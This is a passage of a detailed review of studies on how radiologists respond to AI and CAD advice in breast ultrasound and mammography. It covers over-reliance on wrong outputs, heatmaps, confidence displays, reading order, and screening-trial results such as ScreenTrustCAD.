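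Berg's radiologists also responded to 42.7% of "malignant" outputs when the program raised few false alarms, compared with 23.2% for the original program. They may have learned to trust it, but with fewer false alarms, a larger share of the "malignant" outputs were for real cancers, which tend to look suspicious anyway. The doctored versions also had two outputs instead of the original four, so their advice was less finely graded.

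Making readers more responsive to AI has a drawback that AUC doesn't measure. In Barinov's experiment, agreement between pairs of radiologists rose from 0.42–0.55 unaided to 0.62–0.75 with concurrent AI, on a scale where 1 means that they ranked the lesions identically. With AI, they agreed with one another more than each had agreed with their own unaided ratings four weeks earlier (0.53–0.60). This is welcome if the AI is right, but if it is wrong, a second radiologist who has seen the same output is less likely to catch the error.

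### Which way decisions change

Mango, Sun and colleagues, in *Should we ignore, follow, or biopsy?*, tested Koios's program with a larger group of 15 physicians: 11 radiologists, two surgeons and two obstetrician-gynaecologists. Each read 750 lesions twice, four weeks apart, once with AI and once without. They read some lesions with AI first and others without it first, which avoids the main flaw in Barinov's design. The average AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87, and 14 of the 15 physicians did better with AI.

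The physicians also assessed another 150 lesions twice under identical conditions. Their two ratings of the same lesion fell on different sides of the border between 3 and 4A, which separates follow-up from biopsy, in 13.6% of cases without AI and 10.8% with it. Readers in the CAD trial had been similarly inconsistent. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, calls the gain in AUC modest and considers the greater consistency more relevant to practice.

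Readers were sometimes right to override this program. A positive output had a likelihood ratio of 1.98, so it roughly doubled the odds of cancer. Assuming that the reader and the program don't tend to make the same mistakes, a positive output would raise a lesion's estimated risk from 0.5% to 1%, which still belongs in BI-RADS category 3. If the reader's initial estimate were 1.5%, the risk would rise to 2.9%, which warrants a biopsy. Whether the output should change the decision therefore depends on the reader's initial estimate. Readers seldom write this down, and a BI-RADS 3 assessment covers both cases.

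Few papers separate changes for the better from changes for the worse. *Performance of Computer-Aided Diagnosis in Ultrasonography for Detection of Breast Lesions* (Yongping, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) does so for two radiologists who rated 398 lesions, first alone and then with S-Detect. Surgeons later removed all the lesions, 150 of which were cancers. The researchers counted ratings of 4B and above as cancer and 4A and below as benign.

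| Change after S-Detect | Radiologist with 1 year's experience | Radiologist with 5 years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, wrong to right | 38 | 30 |
| Cancer, right to wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Benign lesion, wrong to right | 18 | 4 |
| Benign lesion, right to wrong | 36 | 38 |

The novice's changes were for the better in 56 cases and for the worse in 36. The more experienced radiologist's changes were for the better in 34 cases and for the worse in 39, although catching 30 cancers might justify many false alarms.

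These numbers are weak evidence that S-Detect persuaded the radiologists, however, because the protocol largely determined the changes. It raised the category by one level if S-Detect classified either of two views as "possibly malignant", and lowered it by one level if both were "possibly benign". The benefit is also smaller than it looks. Under BI-RADS, a 4A lesion already needs a biopsy, so moving a cancer from 4A to 4B would not have changed the woman's care.

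In a study by Interlenghi and colleagues, a radiologist with 34 years' experience reviewed 123 lesions together with the program's BI-RADS category for each, and could accept or change it. All the women had had biopsies, but the radiologist did not know the results. The radiologist accepted 114 categories and changed nine. Six changes moved a benign lesion from category 3 to 4, which would have meant a needless biopsy. The other three moved a lesion from 4 to 5, which would have made no practical difference.

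The paper presents the six lesions that the radiologist moved up to category 4 as cases in which the program outperformed the expert. All six were benign. But of the 14 lesions the program had put in category 3, 13 were benign and one was a cancer, so the radiologist must have accepted the program's category for the cancer. One lesion is too few to judge experts in general, but this was the most serious error in the set, and a log of overrides would not have shown it because it was among the 114 cases where the radiologist and the program agreed.

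### Sparing women a biopsy

Much of the interest in ultrasound AI comes from the hope of moving benign 4A lesions down to category 3. Many researchers test this by calculating what would happen if the software's "benign" always overrode the radiologist's 4A, without studying how readers would respond. In a study of residents that Interlenghi and colleagues describe, this rule raised specificity from 19.5–48.7% to 46.0–76.1%, while sensitivity stayed above 92.7%.

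The results for missed cancers vary a good deal. *Diagnostic Value of Breast Lesions* reports that S-Detect-style downgrading could have spared 23 of 42 asymptomatic women a biopsy without missing any cancers. But only two of the 42 lesions were malignant, and finding no cancers among 23 lesions is compatible with a true malignancy rate of up to about 12%. In *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a model reclassified 59.6% of 458 cases as low risk, and 1.5% of the reclassified cases were malignant. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Breast Cancer and Molecular Subtype Diagnosis* calculates that another model would cut unnecessary biopsies of 4A lesions by 68%, with a false-negative rate of 10.4%, which the paper describes as low.

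One standard for judging such figures is BI-RADS category 3, which allows a cancer risk of up to 2%. By that standard, no more than one in 50 downgraded lesions should be malignant. Interlenghi's program exceeded this limit in both of its external test sets. In the first set, one of the 14 lesions it put in category 3 was malignant, and in the second, three of 12 were. Radiologists had sent all these lesions for biopsy, so they were harder to classify than the average lump, but lesions sent for biopsy are the ones anyone would want to downgrade.

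Even a good program can fail. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 category 4A lesions are cancers, and that the program has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 74%, about what Zhao and colleagues report for S-Detect. It would move 703 benign lesions and four cancers to category 3. Only 0.6% of the downgraded lesions would be malignant, well within the limit for category 3.

But S-Detect reached that sensitivity on all the cancers in the study, including obvious ones. The cancers that radiologists put in 4A look nearly benign, and many are likely to be hard for a program to recognize too. If its sensitivity for these were 60%, it would downgrade 20 of the 50, and 2.8% of the downgraded lesions would be malignant. To keep that share within 2%, it would need a sensitivity of at least 71% on 4A cancers. A clinic can't tell from a manufacturer's overall figure whether the program meets that threshold.

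Two newer reports reach different conclusions. Hall (2026) describes a retrospective study of 600 lesions in which specificity was 70% for radiologists and 86% with Koios's software. The software downgraded 43% of the cases that radiologists had put in category 3 or higher, and two of the downgraded cases were cancers. If nearly all 600 lesions were in those categories, about 0.8% of the downgraded cases were cancers, which is well below the limit.

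In pregnant and breastfeeding women, by contrast, AI software recommended biopsy for 37.1% of benign lesions and radiologists for 21%, although both had a sensitivity of 80% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The software's training data had not included fluid collections or skin lesions. Dennis Dwan of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues warn that such output could bias less experienced radiologists towards biopsy. Radiologists who had learned to trust the software on ordinary lumps would have little reason to expect the extra biopsy recommendations.

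Radiologists used S-Detect's advice in a prospective Chinese study of 313 lesions. Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast ultrasound study* reports that it improved the accuracy of 15 radiologists from smaller or rural hospitals, none of them expert in breast ultrasound. Part of the change came from lesions that moved from category 4A to 3, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD improves radiologists' breast ultrasound reading performance*. Radiologists without this expertise have the most to gain from a program that outperforms them, but they are probably also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

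### What an average gain conceals

Most reader studies report only whether performance improved overall. *Evaluation of AI diagnostic systems for breast ultrasound* (Tsuyuzaki, Fujioka and colleagues, 2025) compared how three Japanese radiologists rated 171 masses alone and, more than a month later, with BU-CAD, a Taiwanese AI program. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.948. The two less experienced radiologists, who had scored 0.881 and 0.832 without it, improved significantly with its help. The most experienced radiologist improved from 0.950 to 0.968, which could be chance. All three roughly halved their reading times, to three or four seconds.

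The program misclassified about 14 of the 171 masses, seven of them cancers. The radiologists' readings of those 14 would be better evidence of whether they relied too much on the program than their readings of the other 157, but an AUC combines all 171. The radiologists may have read faster because they spent less time on easy cases or because they stopped checking the program's output.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, examined the software's errors separately. Six radiologists in South Korea read 258 examinations, half showing cancers, and read them again two weeks later with the program Vis-BUS. Their pooled AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953. Sensitivity rose from 94.2% to 96.3% and specificity from 64.0% to 71.6%, but neither of these increases was significant.

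Vis-BUS on its own was wrong about 33 of the examinations. For these, the median number of radiologists who got the answer right fell from three of the six without AI to two with it. Combining the paper's counts for the 33 with each radiologist's overall accuracy gives the following split:

| Examinations | Readings | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 that the AI classified correctly | 1,350 | 1,134 (84%) | 1,228 (91%) |
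| 33 that the AI misclassified | 198 | 90 (45%) | 71 (36%) |

The overall gain of 75 correct readings combines a gain of 94 when the AI was right with a loss of 19 when it was wrong. On average, a wrong output did somewhat more harm than a correct one did good, but the radiologists still improved overall because the AI was right 87% of the time. If they had responded the same way to a less accurate program, the benefit would have disappeared once its accuracy fell below about 58%. Practice is unlikely to explain the pattern. All the radiologists read without AI first, so practice should have helped them both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

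The paper's breakdown of the errors is not reliable enough to show how many of the 19 lost readings were missed cancers and how many were needless biopsies. For example, it reports that the AI caught five cancers that all six unaided radiologists missed, but two of those radiologists missed only four cancers each.

Individual radiologists' results also changed in opposite directions with AI, which the averages don't show. One breast specialist with 17 years' experience found eight more cancers with AI but also recalled 15 more women with benign lesions, and the median reading time fell from nine seconds to three. The three radiologists with one year's experience recalled far fewer women with benign lesions, and their specificity rose by between 12 and 21 points. Across the six radiologists, specificity ranged from 41% to 76% without AI and from 61% to 81% with it. This resembles the drift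 towards a common operating point in the mammography experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues. At least one author is affiliated with Barreleye, the company that makes Vis-BUS, which if anything makes the unfavourable result on the 33 errors more credible.

### Planted errors and recorded overrides

Ultrasound has no real counterpart to the mammography experiments in which researchers deliberately gave radiologists wrong advice. Berg's group did plant advice, but it was better than the program's own. The closest experiment used written cases instead of images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 fictional cases with the help of ChatGPT, describing mammography or ultrasound findings. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate wrong by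 33 to 80 percentage points. Twenty radiology residents in Turkey each saw one version of every case and chose what to do next.

| Residents | Correct management, sensible estimate | Correct management, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced, with a completed breast rotation (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In the cancer cases, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. They had some awareness of the problem, as their median confidence in the AI estimate, on a five-point scale, fell from four when the estimate was sensible to three when it was wrong. The advanced residents' median fell from five to one.

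Written cases probably exaggerate how well training protects people from wrong AI estimates. When a description mentions an irregular mass with spiky margins, the difficult part of the reading is already done, and a resident who knows the BI-RADS vocabulary can see at once that a low risk estimate doesn't fit. On a real scan, the resident would first have to decide whether the margin was spiky, with the AI's estimate in view. The study also had no version without an AI estimate, so the drop from 77.3% to 45.3% combines the harm from wrong estimates with any help from sensible ones, as in Dratsch's experiment.

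Prospective records of overrides are scarce too. In the study of 757 women, S-Detect ran on the scanner while the patient was there, but the radiologists recorded their diagnosis before opening the program, so its output did not influence them. Zhao and colleagues can therefore report how often S-Detect was right when the radiologists were wrong, but not whether the radiologists would have changed their diagnosis after seeing its output.

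Live scanning could change the answer in either direction. Kwon's radiologists had only saved images, so when the AI output surprised them, they could only look at the same picture again. A person holding the probe can tilt it, press on the lump and check whether a suspicious edge is still visible from another angle. This gives them a way to catch the software's mistakes, but an operator who trusts the software could also keep scanning until the picture matches its output.

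## Experiments on when and how the AI's opinion is shown

A hospital that buys an AI program can't change how often the program is wrong, but it may be able to choose when the output appears and whether it comes with a warning, a confidence figure or a heatmap. Researchers have tested these choices by varying the presentation while keeping the task the same. In some of the most tightly controlled experiments, the participants had never read a mammogram before.

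### At once, on request or afterwards

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, recruited 20 volunteers for each of two experiments at the University of Warwick. The volunteers were about 19 years old on average and had no training in reading mammograms. Kunar used novices because few radiologists have time for the thousands of readings that a test with rare cancers requires, and assumed that experts and novices search images in basically the same way.

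To make the task manageable for beginners, Kunar created the cancer images by pasting one of four cancers onto normal mammograms. Participants judged 1,000 images under each arrangement, 100 of which contained a cancer. Red boxes simulated CAD prompts. Of the 100 cancers, 60 had a box around them, 20 had a box elsewhere in the breast, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the 900 normal images also had a box.

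In the first experiment, the boxes appeared either automatically with the image or only if participants asked for them after giving their own answer. Participants asked for them on 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed more cancers with boxes on request than with automatic boxes (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

That is mostly to be expected, since participants left the software off two-thirds of the time. When they did ask for the AI's opinion, they missed about as many cancers as when the boxes appeared automatically, and a box on a normal image caused more false alarms than one shown from the start. People who ask for a second opinion may already be in doubt, which would make them easier to sway.

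Kunar's participants may have asked for the AI's opinion so seldom partly because the task was tedious. Nearly 14% of their answers came within a fifth of a second, too fast for anyone to have searched the image, and Kunar discarded them. In contrast, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, ran an online experiment with only 15 mammograms and put the AI's suggestion behind a button. Their 92 radiologists, two-thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe, looked at it in 84% of cases.

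Earlier researchers had found more benefit in software that shows its findings only when readers ask for them. Samulski and colleagues (2010) let readers probe locations on a mammogram to see whether CAD had found anything there. Hupse and colleagues (2013) found that readers detected masses better with interactive CAD than with automatic prompts. Kunar objects that cancers were common in the 2013 test set and that readers saw some of the mammograms more than once.

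Probing also reveals less than a request did at Warwick. A reader who probes a spot gets the software's assessment of something the reader has already noticed. The software therefore can't alert the reader to a lesion the reader never looked at, or reassure the reader by an absence of marks on the rest of the breast. Both could happen to Kunar's participants, who saw whatever the software had marked on the whole image.

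In the second experiment, participants always saw the boxes, either with the image or after giving a first answer. Answering first reduced misses from 29% to 21%, with no significant change in false alarms. The effect depended on the kind of image:

| Image | Effect of answering before seeing the boxes |
|---|---|
| Cancer with a box around it | More misses (11% against 6%) |
| Cancer with a box in the wrong place | Fewer misses |
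| Cancer with no box | No significant difference |
| Normal image with a box | No significant difference |
| Normal image with no box | No significant difference |

Answering before seeing the software's boxes improved results only on images that had a cancer and a box in the wrong place. It did not clearly help when the software failed to mark a cancer, which was the error that hurt performance in Taib's experiment with NHS readers. It also did not reduce the false alarms caused by boxes on normal images.

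The improvement has two possible explanations, and only the first would mean that participants found more cancers. Participants who searched before a box appeared may have found the cancer without being distracted, and a box elsewhere then gave them no reason to change their answer from "cancer" to "no cancer". But participants reported only whether there was a cancer, not where, so someone who overlooked it, saw the misplaced box and changed their answer to "cancer" would also have been scored as correct. Kunar leans towards this second explanation. If it explained the whole improvement, though, misplaced boxes should also have caused more false alarms on normal images when they came second, and they didn't.

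Kunar also calculated how well participants could tell cancers from normal images, separately from their general readiness to say "cancer". This ability did not differ overall between the two orders, but people who answered before seeing the AI's opinion were readier to say "cancer". That should have produced more false alarms, and Kunar calls the combination puzzling. The participants also worked very fast, taking about 1.25 seconds for a first answer.

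People who read the image first may search it less carefully because they know help is coming. Du-Crow and colleagues (2019), whom Kunar cites, tracked people's eyes and found that they covered less of the image before CAD appeared than when they worked without CAD. Kunar takes the lower miss rate as evidence against this worry. But the second Warwick experiment had no condition without CAD, so it can't show how well people would have searched without it.

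### Warning people that the software makes mistakes

Later experiments at Warwick (2023) tested whether warning people that the software is fallible would keep them from relying on it too heavily. The volunteers, again untrained, read about either the benefits or the dangers of the red boxes. A sentence in bold red type warning that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer made no difference.

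A stronger warning worked better. Participants who received it raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer of the masses whose box was in the wrong place, and correct boxes still helped them. Half the images in that experiment contained a mass. When the researchers reduced this to one in ten, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. The second result is more relevant to screening, where cancers are rarer still.

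The stronger version also told one group to use the boxes and the other to ignore them, so the difference between the groups partly measures how well people follow instructions. The experiment had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from the praise that one group read.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with radiologists. Beforehand, some watched a video of experts discussing the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, while others watched no video. The radiologists then gave each breast a BI-RADS category, with a supposed AI suggestion available for each. The researchers had made eight of the 30 suggestions wrong, six by one category and two by two categories.

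Overall, radiologists chose the right category for 78% of breasts when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. None of the videos significantly changed their errors. More than half of these radiologists read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used CAD or AI, so they had little experience to help them judge the advice.

This is weaker evidence against warnings than it seems. The 92 radiologists averaged about 13 per experimental group, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. In at least one comparison, the researchers also averaged errors in a way that lets a rating one category too high cancel out a rating one category too low. Half of the wrong suggestions were too high and half too low, so if the researchers compared the video groups in the same way, they would not have detected the benefit of a warning that protected radiologists equally well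 against both.

### Heatmaps and altered advice

Filippo Pesapane's group at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan reported a much more hopeful result with heatmaps in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026). AuntMinnieEurope describes the study in *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They worked first unaided, then with AI recommendations, and then with recommendations and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions.

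The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which works backwards from the score a neural network has given to a category to find which regions of the image raised that score most. It shows them as a blurry coloured patch over the mammogram.

Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's BI-RADS-like recommendations by one category. That makes 60 altered cases, and the advice came before the radiologist's own decision in half of the readings and after it in the other half:

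| When the advice appeared | Error counted | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | Followed the wrong advice | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first reading | Changed a correct reading to match the wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The researchers call the second error "anchoring", meaning anchoring on the software's opinion.

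Inexperienced radiologists followed wrong advice more often (41.7%) than the most experienced ones (30.0%), and heatmaps reduced the inexperienced group's rate to 20.0%. Each group had two radiologists, and the gap between 41.7% and 30.0% is seven decisions out of 60. On the cases that the researchers had not altered, accuracy was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps.

Halving the number of errors is a large effect for a heatmap, and the study's design allows two other explanations. One is that the heatmap session appears to have come last for everyone. By then the radiologists were seeing the same 200 mammograms for the third time, and some may have learned to distrust the AI's advice after a session in which nearly a third of it was off by a category.

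The other, more serious possibility is that the Milan heatmaps worked because they exposed a kind of error that researchers can create but real programs rarely make. The researchers changed the recommendation but not the network, so unless they also changed the heatmaps, these still showed what the network had responded to. If the network rated a mass as suspicious and the researchers lowered the category to "probably benign", the heatmap would still highlight the mass, which would give the radiologist a clue that something was wrong. In ordinary use, a program that misses a cancer will often produce a heatmap that doesn't highlight it either.

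The statistics also don't fit together well. The researchers report that, after adjustment, heatmaps multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.71. The raw counts give 0.38, a considerably larger effect, and 360 decisions by six people would normally produce a much wider interval. For changed readings, the figures are 0.61 adjusted and 0.41 raw. The direction is the same either way, but the size of the benefit is doubtful even within this experiment.

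### Heatmaps that share the software's mistakes

An experiment with BI-RADS 4 lesions avoided the problem of altered advice by showing radiologists a real network's output, including its mistakes. Four radiologists at one hospital classified 200 masses on cropped mammograms as benign or malignant. All the masses had been suspicious enough to biopsy, and about half were cancers. The network had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 70%, so it was no more accurate than the radiologists, who classified 75.0% of the masses correctly without it.

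The radiologists first saw a heatmap, then the network's classification and its certainty. The heatmap alone did not significantly improve their accuracy, and 55% of the changes they made based on it were wrong. Once they had seen all three, their accuracy reached 77.8%. Because the heatmap always came first, some radiologists may have held back from changing their assessments, knowing that the classification would follow.

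The four radiologists also found the heatmaps hard to read at first. The network responded mainly to the zone where a mass meets the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists looked for signs such as asymmetry and distortion. Three of the four still valued the heatmap as a check on whether the network was working sensibly, a different use from deciding whether a mass is cancer.

In the online experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, heatmaps made no significant difference either, although radiologists opened them in 83% of the cases where they could. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, colouring the areas most likely to look abnormal. If the drawings followed the images rather than the false suggestions, they should have given readers the same kind of clue as in Milan, but it did not noticeably help them. Some radiologists could also see a bar chart of the features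 that had supposedly influenced the AI, such as the shape and margin of a mass. They looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

Real heatmaps often point to the wrong place. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of explanation methods and found none that had tested the effect on readers. It describes a benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues that checked whether the hottest point of each heatmap fell inside a box that radiologists had drawn around the lesion. With Grad-CAM, the method used in Milan, the hottest point fell inside the box 41% of the time, and no more often when the network had correctly identified a cancer. Two related methods scored 30% and 35%. A specialised method in another study reached 64%.

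A badly placed heatmap could mislead readers who use it to decide where to look. It could also help if readers notice that it looks odd and therefore doubt a wrong answer from the program. This would work only if heatmaps looked odd more often when the program is wrong than when it is right, and the benchmark gives little reason to expect that of Grad-CAM.

### Stating how sure the software is

A confidence figure could help readers decide when to defer to the AI, provided it is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The network's certainty figure in the BI-RADS 4 experiment had not been calibrated, but all four radiologists said it affected their trust. They reported changing their minds when it reached 70 to 80% and the heatmap looked plausible.

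They changed about 21 answers each, and 64% of the changes were right. That effect is small compared with their own inconsistency. When they classified the same masses twice without AI, six weeks apart, their agreement with themselves was between 0.31 and 0.60 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If they called about half the masses malignant each time, they each changed roughly 40 to 70 of the 200 answers without any advice.

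Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied the effect of showing clinicians an AI's confidence in its reading of breast ultrasound images. The 28 American participants were mostly radiologists, with some oncologists and other clinicians. They judged images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with the AI's classification. In later rounds they also saw the probability of each diagnosis, then an outline of the suspected tumour, and finally an outline that distinguished areas of high and low confidence. The AI was right 81% of the time.

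High confidence scores made clinicians trust the AI more, but also made them rely on it too much and diagnose less accurately. Low scores made them slower and less inclined to agree with the AI. Some of the added explanations raised their stress. An earlier study by the same research group found that neither confidence scores nor outlines improved trust.

The way clinicians answered probably exaggerated the over-reliance. Once the AI was on, they rated their agreement with its answer from 1 to 5 and entered their own diagnosis only if the rating was below 3. A clinician who was unsure and chose 3 therefore ended up with the AI's diagnosis. The rounds are also hard to compare because everyone did them in the same order and each round had only ten images.

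### What reading first protects and what it costs

In Milan, radiologists made almost as many errors when the advice came after their own reading (61) as when it came before (65). The 61 may be the worse result, because it includes only cases where the first reading was right. If first readings were right as often as unaided ones (86%), the radiologists gave up about 39% of their correct opinions. The 65 may include some wrong categories that they would have chosen without the advice. The researchers suggest that a safer workflow may need an unaided first reading, but their results offer little support for this.

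Barinov's ultrasound radiologists, by contrast, seemed to cling to their first opinions and gained less from good advice as a result. A simple formula shows why the same stubbornness can help in one setting and hurt in another. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right and the reader alone would be wrong, *r* the share in which the reader alone would be right and the AI is wrong, and *s* the share of disagreements in which the reader gives way. Then, for a yes-or-no decision:

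accuracy with AI = accuracy alone + s × (a − r)

If reading first only makes readers give way to the AI less often, it lowers *s*. That improves accuracy if the reader is right in most disagreements and reduces it if the AI is. Which of them is right more often can also differ between women with and without cancer. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the reader and the AI each find 11 cancers that the other misses, so changing *s* does not change the number of cancers found. Among healthy women, the AI is wrong in 573 disagreements and the reader in 374. A reader who gave way in half of all disagreements instead of a quarter would therefore recall about 50 more healthy women.

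To do better on both sides, readers have to defer to the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The strong Warwick warning seems to have achieved this when half the images contained a mass. The Milan heatmaps may have done so too, but the accuracy figures for the unaltered cases compare reading with heatmaps to unaided reading, so they don't show whether the heatmaps also made radiologists less willing to accept good advice from the AI.

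In Kunar's figures, answering before seeing the AI's marks led to five more misses per 100 cancers that had a correct box, but 14 to 28 fewer per 100 other cancers. The range depends on whether the overall averages weight the three kinds of cancer image equally or by their number. As a rough estimate, the two reading orders would therefore produce the same number of misses if the software correctly marked between 74% and 85% of cancers. At Warwick it marked 60%, which favoured answering first.

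In the 2023 comparison by Sharma and colleagues, the AI flagged 80% of all cancers, including interval cancers, so a current program could be above or below the threshold. The behaviour of students looking at pasted-in tumours is not enough evidence for a clinic to set its reading order, and people would probably rely more on a program that was right more often. But the estimate does suggest that reading first has a greater downside as software improves, because more of the first opinions it protects are wrong.

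It also matters how readers respond when the AI disagrees with their first opinion. The Romanian residents who revised their BI-RADS categories gave Cîrlig and colleagues a fairly even mix of reasons. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had missed, sometimes they trusted it more than themselves, and sometimes the reason was different or unclear. A resident who defers to the AI without looking at the image again has no chance of spotting its mistake. At Warwick, participants took about half a second to give their second answers, less than half the time they took for their first.

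## What happened in screening trials and everyday services

In screening trials and everyday services, software errors occur at their natural rate and readers' decisions affect real women. Most results show how many cancers readers and software found together, but only a few show how individual disagreements ended.

### CAD in American clinics

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for mammograms read with it. By 2008, radiologists used CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

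In 2007, Fenton, Taplin and Carney published the first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary clinics. It covered 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, seven of which started using CAD during that time. After adopting CAD, those seven recalled 32% more women and biopsied 20% more, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). The number of cancers they found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

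Lehman's group repeated the comparison with 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. The gap in sensitivity was wider among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, at 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it.

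Lehman and colleagues raise the possibility that radiologists passed over cancers that CAD had left unmarked, which could explain that gap. Their data can't confirm this because the registries recorded whether the radiologist used CAD, how the radiologist rated the mammogram and whether the woman had cancer within a year, but not where CAD had put its marks. These radiologists also worked at some sites with CAD and others without, so differences between the sites could explain part of the gap. Fenton's rise in recalls is just as hard to interpret. Radiologists may have acted on false prompts, or they may have become more willing to recall women in general.

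### Five kinds of flag in Stockholm

The ScreenTrustCAD trial, which ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022, recorded the source of each flag and what happened next. Two radiologists and the AI program Insight MMG independently assessed every examination. The AI flagged any examination it scored at 53.4 or higher out of 100. If any of the three flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion between two radiologists, who could see the AI's score and marks for every case.

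The main result came from *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023). Two radiologists and the AI each read every woman's mammograms, so the researchers could work out what any pair of them would have achieved. The first radiologist and the AI together would have led to 261 cancer diagnoses and 1,556 recalls, compared with 250 diagnoses and 1,629 recalls for the two radiologists. The first radiologist and the AI raised 21% more flags, but the consensus discussion dismissed so many that recalls were lower.

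Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, then sorted the flagged examinations by who had flagged them:

| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer | Share of flags ending in a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
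| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 28% |

(The rows add up to 1,353 recalls, five more than the published total. This analysis covers 54,991 women, 590 fewer than the main report, and 34 fewer cancers. A group with that much cancer probably consisted largely of women who had reported a lump.)

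In the first two rows, only one of the three readers had raised a flag. The panel recalled women three times as often when that reader was a radiologist rather than AI, but it found cancer in 0.5% of the women flagged by one radiologist and 1.0% of those flagged only by AI (last column). These percentages are based on nine and 19 cancers, so the difference could be due to chance.

It can't explain the contrast between the third and fourth rows. The two groups were almost the same size. When the AI agreed with one radiologist, the panel recalled 244 women and found 61 cancers. When two radiologists agreed and the AI did not, the panel recalled 360 women and found nine cancers.

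Some of the cancers AI finds are in situ, meaning they have not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those would never have harmed the woman. Counting only invasive cancers narrows the gap between recalls prompted by AI and those prompted by radiologists alone, but doesn't close it. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports invasive cancer in 13% of women recalled after an AI-only flag and 3% of those recalled after one radiologist's flag. The figure was 17.9% when the AI and one radiologist both flagged the mammogram, and 2.3% when two radiologists did.

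### Distrust or good judgement?

Dembrower and colleagues suspected in 2023 that panel members were "nudged towards a negative decision" when they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. In a statement from the hospital, Capio S:t Göran, Karin Dembrower adds that radiologists tend to agree with one another because they see the same things. The way panel members were chosen may also have favoured human flags. The hospital had 11 breast radiologists and chose panel members by availability, so the person who had raised a flag sometimes sat on the panel and could argue for it, while nobody was there to argue for the AI's flags.

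This may all be true, but the recall rates and yields don't prove it. A panel that recalls only the most suspicious cases from a group will find cancer in a large share of them, whether or not it treats the group fairly.

Suppose a hypothetical panel recalls any woman whose chance of cancer, after it reviews the images carefully, is above 2%. It receives 1,000 flags raised only by AI, of which 950 are obviously harmless specks of calcium and 50 look suspicious, with a 20% chance of cancer. It also receives 1,000 flags from single radiologists, of which 850 are obviously harmless and 150 are faint shadows with a 3% chance of cancer. The panel recalls 5% of the AI-only group and finds cancer in 20% of those recalled, while it recalls 15% of the single-radiologist group and finds cancer in 3% of those recalled. These figures closely resemble the Stockholm ones, and the panel applied the same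 rule to everyone.

This example is plausible. At UCLA, many of the AI's false alarms were benign calcifications, which a radiologist can often dismiss at a glance. According to AuntMinnie, the Stockholm researchers acknowledge that AI-flagged mammograms may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, which would lower recalls even if radiologists didn't mistrust the AI.

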